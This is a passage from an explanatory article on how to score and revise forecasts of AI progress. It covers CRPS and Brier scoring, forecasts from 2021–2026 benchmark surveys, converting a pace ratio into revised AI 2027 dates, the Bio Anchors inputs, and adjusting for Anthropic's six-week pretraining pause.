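where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of it below z.

In this invented case, two forecasters both expect a time horizon to double four times in two years:

| | Narrow band | Wide band |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.4 doublings | 0.8 doublings |
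| 80% band | 3.5–4.5 | 3.0–5.0 |
| Pace if the outcome is 3.2 doublings | 0.80x | 0.80x |
| CRPS if the outcome is 3.2 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| CRPS if the outcome is 3.8 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The pace is the same for both forecasters because it depends only on the median. The forecaster with the wide band scores better if there are 3.2 doublings, and the one with the narrow band scores better if there are 3.8. But a band can be too wide. With a standard deviation of 2.4 doublings, the band would easily include 3.2, but the CRPS would be 0.67. Predicting exactly four doublings, as a scenario does, would score 0.80.

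### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned the platform Hypermind to forecast the best scores on four AI benchmarks. The best known were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level. For June 2022 the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%, both outside the 90% intervals. The other two results fell inside theirs, so the 90% intervals covered 50% of the results.

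The MATH result came from a new model, Minerva, and appeared on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Until then the record had been about 7%. If the result had appeared a day later, the forecast would have been somewhat too high instead of far too low.

The platform may have caused part of the problem. In a comment on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), a participant recalled that Hypermind had limited how wide a forecast could be. A grader who finds narrow bands should therefore check whether the platform allowed wider ones.

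In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. MATH reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast, and MMLU reached 86.4%, the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low. Steinhardt warns that two results are a very small sample. They also don't rule out that his bands were too wide, because an underconfident forecaster would see most outcomes land near the middle.

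The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also held in 2022, was much larger, with 172 questions about threats to humanity and 169 participants, who were either superforecasters (people with excellent records in general forecasting) or domain experts. Its benchmark questions were about 2024, so Steinhardt used Metaculus's newer forecasts as a stand-in for the outcomes. If the superforecasters' distributions were sound, the chance of a score above their 95th percentile should have been 5%. Based on Metaculus's forecasts, it was about 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU. For the experts' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% and 30%.

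The actual results justified that suspicion. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has graded 38 questions, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
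| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question alone, these probabilities correspond to Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. One such event proves little, since someone who gives 2.3% to each of 43 events should expect about one of them to happen. But all four outcomes were surprising in the same direction. *Hurtling through 2026* also reports that several AI systems got perfect scores in 2026, so the Olympiad result was not a fluke.

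Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. An average over all topics would hide how much worse the superforecasters were on AI, so a band for AI progress should be judged by its forecasters' record on AI questions.

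A score also needs a baseline. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

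### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest survey, in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025, did better. Epoch AI compared the medians with the results and counted how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
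| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

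The median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, yet 70% of the intervals contained the result, so many respondents knew they might be far off. SWE-bench Verified had the highest coverage even though the median was seven points too high. The revenue forecasts clearly failed, partly because they started from an outdated value of $4.7 billion when the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. The outdated value doesn't explain the whole miss, since even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

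The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the final score, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it.

Across the seven questions, about 702 of the 906 valid intervals (77.5%) contained the outcome. Everyone who answered a question was tested against the same outcome, so these were not 906 independent tests. Treating them as independent would give a margin of error of less than three points. Using the spread between the seven questions instead gives an average of 77% with a margin of about ten points, which is compatible with both good calibration and moderate overconfidence. Intervals were optional, and well under half of the respondents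 gave valid ones. Those who did may have thought harder about uncertainty than the rest.

The survey's yes-or-no questions show how much a single outcome can matter. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, which gives a Brier score of

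(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

That is slightly worse than saying 50% every time. If OpenAI had left the last rating unchanged, the score would have been 0.12.

### Expert forecasts for 2026

The AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Those forecasts run to the end of December, so final grading isn't possible until then.

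Some results are already available for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. In spring 2026, the institute asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, when the record was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an increase nearly as large as the experts had expected over eight months.

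Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, graded his own forecasts and other people's in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the total was $100 billion by July.

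Todd counts three of five outcomes inside his forecast intervals and two outside, with both of those forecasts much too slow. Even if these were well-calibrated 80% intervals, three or fewer of the five outcomes would fall inside them about a quarter of the time.

Grading before the deadline also biases the count. If a record score passes the top of a band in July, the forecast has already failed, but a score still below the band could rise into it by December. So an early check can find forecasts that were too slow but not those that were too fast. For example, Todd's median of $225 billion for revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but nobody could count it as a miss in October. This bias can't explain FrontierMath, where AI reached a score in 2026 that Todd had expected around 2030.

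The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

### The surprise of November 2026

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model gave each of its authors a probability distribution for AI's effect on the pace of progress. Even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x or more in November. Lifland and colleagues reported this after deriving a figure of 1.7x from METR's study of Anthropic.

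This is weaker evidence against the model than it appears, because the forecast was about the true acceleration and 1.7x is an estimate. Noise makes an estimate more likely than the true value to land above 1.7x, so the chance of this result was higher than 4% even if the model was right.

An example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the August median was 1.3x, the chance of 1.7x or more was exactly 4%, and the logarithm of the acceleration follows a bell curve. Its standard deviation is then 0.15. METR's staff would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. Treating that range as an 80% interval, and attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI, gives the estimate an error of 0.26 on the same scale. The estimate should therefore vary around the August median with a standard deviation of

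√(0.15² + 0.26²) ≈ 0.30

and it will be 1.7x or higher about 19% of the time. A smaller error, based only on the 95% interval of 1.5–2.8x for Anthropic's benchmark scores, gives 9%.

How much this should lower confidence in the model depends on the alternative. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure of the model and gave the other 20% to a rival model with a median of 1.7x. If the rival model were right, an estimate of 1.7x or more would have a 50% chance.

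| Error in the November estimate | Chance of 1.7x or more under the August model | Confidence in the August model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 24% |
| Benchmark interval only | 9% | 42% |
| METR's full range | 19% | 60% |

If we use METR's full range, the surprise is a good reason to doubt the model but not enough to discard it. A forecaster who trusted the model completely would only raise the estimated acceleration from 1.3x to about 1.4x. Better data would make the test more conclusive, and Ajeya Cotra of METR has called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

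People also tend to notice the surprising results among many predictions. If a model makes twenty independent predictions, the chance that at least one lands in a 4% tail is 56%. Selection is a weak explanation here, because the whole forecast depends on AI's effect on research, and 1.7x was even less likely under the other authors' distributions.

Lifland and colleagues knew the model might be wrong, and in August some of them adjusted its output for unknown errors. They mostly allowed for progress being slower than the model implied. Halstead, for instance, cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Such an adjustment does not account for the possibility that progress will be faster than the model implied.

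Some of the surprise was avoidable. In September the report accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated the speed-up at 1.5x or more, and thezvi argues that anyone making a major revision in November had made a mistake earlier. That criticism is fair for forecasters who hadn't revised by October. For the August forecast, METR's 1.9x for benchmark scores is more relevant. It covers the whole period since October 2025, so some of the acceleration was probably under way by August, and the band should have allowed for errors about the present as well as the future.

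### Why one year is weak evidence

If a forecaster gives 80% bands for ten benchmarks that always move together, all ten results might fall inside the bands in four years out of five and outside them in the fifth. Long-run coverage would be exactly 80%, but a grader who saw only one year would find 100% or 0% and draw the wrong conclusion.

Real questions are less strongly correlated, but the problem remains. Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability. If the hits and misses on the survey's seven questions had an average correlation of 0.5, they would provide only as much information as 1.75 independent questions. The standard error of their coverage would be about 30 percentage points, compared with 15 for seven independent questions.

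Two of Steinhardt's first four results, MATH and MMLU, fell outside their 90% intervals. If the four benchmarks were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have only a 5% chance of two or more misses. But MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models. Counting them as one question leaves one miss out of three, and a calibrated forecaster would have a 27% chance of at least one.

Todd's misses also had a common cause. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so several of his forecasts were too low. Forecasting ten more benchmarks would mostly have tested the same judgement again.

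Forecasting methods can share errors too. In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods of predicting when the Automated Coder would arrive gave similar dates. But he had guessed the parameters for all three, and they fed into the same model of AI progress, so their agreement was weaker support than agreement among three separate forecasters would have been.

Results from several years are more useful than results from one, especially if they include both slow and fast periods. So far, AI benchmark scores and revenue have exceeded expectations more often than they have fallen short, which is a reason to widen the fast side of a new band more than the slow side. Scores can also fall short, as they did on SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

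The most important forecasts take the longest to check. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. Knowing how accurately each group forecasts yearly benchmarks may not help us decide which to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about long-run risks.

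## Turning a pace figure into a revised date

If everything moves at 65% of the predicted pace, an event that a scenario places 33 months after its publication happens after about 51 months, because 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51. In general,

new date = t₀ + (D − t₀) / r

where t₀ is the date the scenario came out, D is the date it gives for the event and r is the pace.

In AI 2027, published on 3 April 2025, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027. That year starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. At 65% of the forecast pace, those intervals become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to June 2029. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project also calculated that a 65% pace would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029.

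The revised date depends on which milestone D refers to. In April the AI Futures Project wrote that a 65% pace would bring the Automated Coder in 2028, slightly later than the February range implies. That fits the scenario's date for the Superhuman Coder, March 2027, which moves to March 2028 at that pace. In August, Kokotajlo put the Automated Coder in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. Both of his dates imply that the Automated Coder arrives around the end of 2026 in the scenario. Starting from March 2027 instead would give October 2027 at 75% and June 2028 at 60%.

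### How errors in the pace affect the date

| Pace | New date for the end of 2027 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | January 2030 | 24 months |
| 0.65 | June 2029 | 18 months |
| 0.75 | December 2028 | 11 months |
| 0.84 | July 2028 | 6 months |
| 0.90 | April 2028 | 4 months |

The 0.58 and the 0.84 are both averages of the same 15 predictions from the February grading, but they lead to dates a year and a half apart.

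Errors matter more when the pace is low. A small change Δr in the pace moves the date by about

(D − t₀) × Δr / r²

For an event 33 months out, a change of one percentage point in the pace shifts the revised date by 0.8 months at a pace of 0.65 but by 0.4 months at 0.90. Overestimating the pace also shifts the date more than underestimating it by the same amount. If the estimate is 0.65, the end of the takeoff comes nine months later, in April 2030, if the true pace is 0.55, and seven months earlier if it is 0.75.

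For the same reason, forecasters shouldn't average several possible paces and then convert the average. If paces of 0.5 and 1 are equally likely, their average of 0.75 gives 44 months, but the arrival times for the two paces, 66 and 33 months, average 49.5. Medians avoid this problem because the median pace converts to the median date.

### Will the pace stay the same?

All these dates assume that AI will keep the pace it has had so far. To drop that assumption, let T be today's date, s the point on the scenario's calendar that AI has reached, and r′ the pace from now on:

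s = t₀ + r(T − t₀)

new date = T + (D − s) / r′

By the end of 2025, nine months at 0.65 had brought AI to the point that the scenario reaches in late September 2025. About 27 months of the scenario remained before the end of its takeoff:

| Pace from January 2026 | End of the takeoff |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | July 2030 |
| 0.65 | June 2029 |
| 0.80 | October 2028 |
| 1.00 | April 2028 |
| 1.50 | July 2027 |

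AI fell only about three months behind the forecast in the nine months that the graders measured. The other fifteen months of the delay come from assuming that it will keep falling behind at the same rate.

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how much the pace would fall if training compute and research staff grew more slowly. It first set the model's parameters so that, without this slowdown, the takeoff happened on the dates implied by a 65% pace. When it added the slowdown, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

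Those dates imply a pace of about 0.5x from January 2026 onwards. This adjustment doesn't count the same delay twice, since compute growth was mostly on pace with the scenario during the months covered by the 65% figure. A delay can also cause further delay. The AI Futures Project expects growth in compute and human labour to slow over time, so a milestone that slips by a year falls in a period of slower growth.

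Automation of AI research could make the revised date earlier. The scenario's path already includes AI speeding up AI research, so a constant 0.65x means that AI at any given level of capability advances 0.65 times as fast as it does in the scenario at that level. The pace would rise above 0.65x if automation helped more than the scenario predicts. The project's model also leaves out AI's help with chip design, which would shorten the takeoff.

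Applying one pace ratio to a forecast stretches every stage by the same factor, which forecasters may not expect. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, later than the adjusted date of mid-2028. But he expected superintelligence to follow about a year later, whereas the adjusted takeoff lasts two years, so both forecasts reach superintelligence at about the same time.

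### How the authors' dates changed in 2026

| Forecast | Latest pace figure | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | None yet | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | 65% | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | 75% | Superhuman AI Researcher around the end of 2028 | Superhuman AI Researcher around 2030 |
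| November 2026 | 75% | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

The Superhuman AI Researcher is a later milestone than the Automated Coder, reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

In April the time horizon affected the revised dates much more than the pace figure did. After METR enlarged its test and measured new models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling. The project mentioned the 65% pace afterwards, as further support for a date in 2028.

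Observer reported that the two-thirds figure had led the forecasters to move their AGI dates to between 2029 and 2032. A pace of 65% doesn't give those years, which look like the same forecasters' January medians for the Automated Coder (late 2029 and early 2032). Their medians for AGI were later.

A pace figure is still a useful check on complicated models. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, while METR's alternative has eight. One of the 33 sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The revised dates for paces of 0.58 and 0.84 differ by only eighteen months, but that stability depends on assuming that the scenario's path has the right shape.

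In August the 75% pace moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder by only one month. If his model's date was in spring 2028, about nine months after the mid-2027 date the pace implied, he gave the pace about a ninth of the weight. A low weight is reasonable because the model's three methods rely on uplift, revenue and time horizons, which also go into the pace figure, so treating the pace figure as a fourth independent method would count the same evidence twice.

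The pace ratio wasn't among the methods that Lifland and colleagues listed in November. They gave these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
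| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that better software alone can cause runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the runs must also match an acceleration of 1.2x in May. These methods also share evidence, and METR's study of Anthropic was the biggest influence on the new forecasts.

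The old conversion would have given a somewhat later date. In the scenario, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives between March and September 2027. At a constant 75% of the scenario's pace, that range becomes October 2027 to June 2028. To reach the milestone by the end of 2027 even if the scenario's date is September, AI would need to progress at about 1.05x the scenario's pace from November 2026 onwards. The November forecast is therefore consistent with a 75% average up to that point, but it requires AI to stop falling further behind, which is plausible if AI-driven research really is ahead of the scenario.

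Zvi thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Naam rejects the fast forecasts because progress on real work inside OpenAI has been slower. A grader who used only that indicator, at 80% success, would get a pace well below 75% and a much later date.

### Comparing inputs and results separately

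A forecast can be wrong about how many resources AI companies will have, or about how much capability those resources will produce. A single pace figure combines the two errors. Forecasters need to separate them before revising a date, because each changes the forecast of future progress differently.

Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, shows why. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI by comparing AI systems with the human brain and other biological quantities, then projected when companies could afford that much. The central estimate was around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But Cotra expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and they actually improved by about 200% a year, or tripled.

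According to Astral Codex Ten, the compute available for training grew 3.6-fold a year. Multiplied by the threefold gain in efficiency, this makes effective compute grow by about 10.7 times a year, allowing for rounding. With Cotra's figure for algorithms and the same growth in compute, it would have been

3.6 × 1.3 ≈ 4.7 times a year

An AI that needs a billion times as much effective compute would take 13.4 years to reach at the slower rate and 8.7 years at the faster one. Measured in effective compute, AI progress was therefore 1.54 times as fast as forecast, even though compute itself was on schedule.

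Applying 1.54x to the rest of the forecast would go wrong as soon as compute growth changed. If it slowed to twofold a year, effective compute would grow 6-fold with real algorithms and 2.6-fold with Cotra's. The pace would then be

ln 6 / ln 2.6 ≈ 1.88

It would have risen from 1.54x even though compute had slowed and algorithms were improving as before. A forecaster can avoid this mistake by correcting only the algorithm figure.

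Climate scientists compare inputs and results in a similar way. A climate model needs a forecast of greenhouse-gas emissions, which can be wrong even when the model's physics is right. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. It compared predicted and observed warming per year, and then warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square metre. Ten projections matched observations of warming per year and 14 matched on warming per unit of forcing, so several had missed mainly because their forcing was wrong.

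The equivalent for AI splits the pace into two factors:

pace of results = pace of inputs × (actual result per unit of input / predicted result per unit of input)

Suppose a forecaster expects training compute to grow 100-fold in two years and the time horizon to double four times, but the horizon doubles only three times, a pace of 0.75x. If compute grew only 32-fold, which is three-quarters of the predicted rise on a logarithmic scale, the second factor is 1, meaning the forecaster was right about what compute would achieve. The new date then depends on when compute reaches the forecast level. If compute did grow 100-fold, the second factor is 0.75, and building more datacentres on the original schedule won't restore the original date.

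The February grading of AI 2027 looks more like the second case, because compute was mostly on pace while several other indicators were behind. But the largest training run probably hadn't grown, and part of the shortfall in uplift came from a wrong starting value.

Compute and algorithms are harder to separate than the multiplication suggests. Estimates of the overall rate of algorithmic progress agree reasonably well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, ranging from 2.8-fold to fourfold a year, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, becomes several times more efficient each year. But *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* describes research from MIT FutureTech which found that most of the past decade's gains came from innovations that save more compute the larger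 the training run is. Innovations that help equally at every scale accounted for less than 10% of the total.

If that is right, slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress. In the Bio Anchors example, effective compute would then grow less than sixfold a year, and milestones would arrive later than a forecaster would expect if they treated the two inputs as independent.

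### Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown

The November forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's documents implied that its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. The project then decided that all its forecasts would describe what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

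A conditional forecast can give a much earlier date than an unconditional one from the same person. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, a 20% chance with one, and a 25% chance to the slowdown itself. The unconditional chance is

0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.2 ≈ 58%

If governments then stop AI development in early 2027 and the milestone doesn't arrive, a grader should set the 70% forecast aside because its condition wasn't met. The grader can still score the 25% chance of a slowdown, which is a separate prediction.

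A smaller test came soon after, on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

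Six weeks without pretraining doesn't mean six weeks without progress, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The project also modelled waiting periods, during which a company can't use a new model to build better ones:

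| Measure | Delay to the Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, which Amodei wants to make law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The second row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay can matter that much to Anthropic's position in the race even if it barely changes when AI reaches a milestone.

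To allow for a pause, a grader can subtract the delay it caused, p, from the time that has passed:

adjusted time ratio = (s − t₀) / (T − t₀ − p)

Suppose that 22 months after publication, the size of Anthropic's largest training run has reached the level the scenario predicted for month 15. The raw ratio is 15/22 = 0.68. If the pause delayed the run by six weeks, the adjusted ratio is 15/20.5 = 0.73. For AI capability as a whole, the delay p is only a few days, so a raw ratio of 0.68 would stay at 0.68. Subtracting six weeks for every indicator would overstate the pace of those that the pause delayed less.

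Delays in releasing a product can matter more than delays in training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026. That is up to four months of deliberate delay for a prediction about public models, but it may not affect a prediction about what companies can do internally.

It is harder to know what would have happened without the pause. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see when pretraining begins. An earlier securities filing, from October, is some evidence for the delay. In it, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement would have carried legal risk. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had reached the point in its normal cycle when it would spend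 its compute on later stages of training.

Forecasters have a reason to accept a company's account of a pause if it excuses a prediction that came true late. They should say in advance which slowdowns would void a forecast, and graders should publish the pace with and without the adjustment. It would also help if someone other than the forecasters estimated p. If a 60–90-day waiting period becomes law, the only estimates of its effect may come from the AI Futures Project's model, and an error in that model could distort both the forecast and the adjustment used in grading it.
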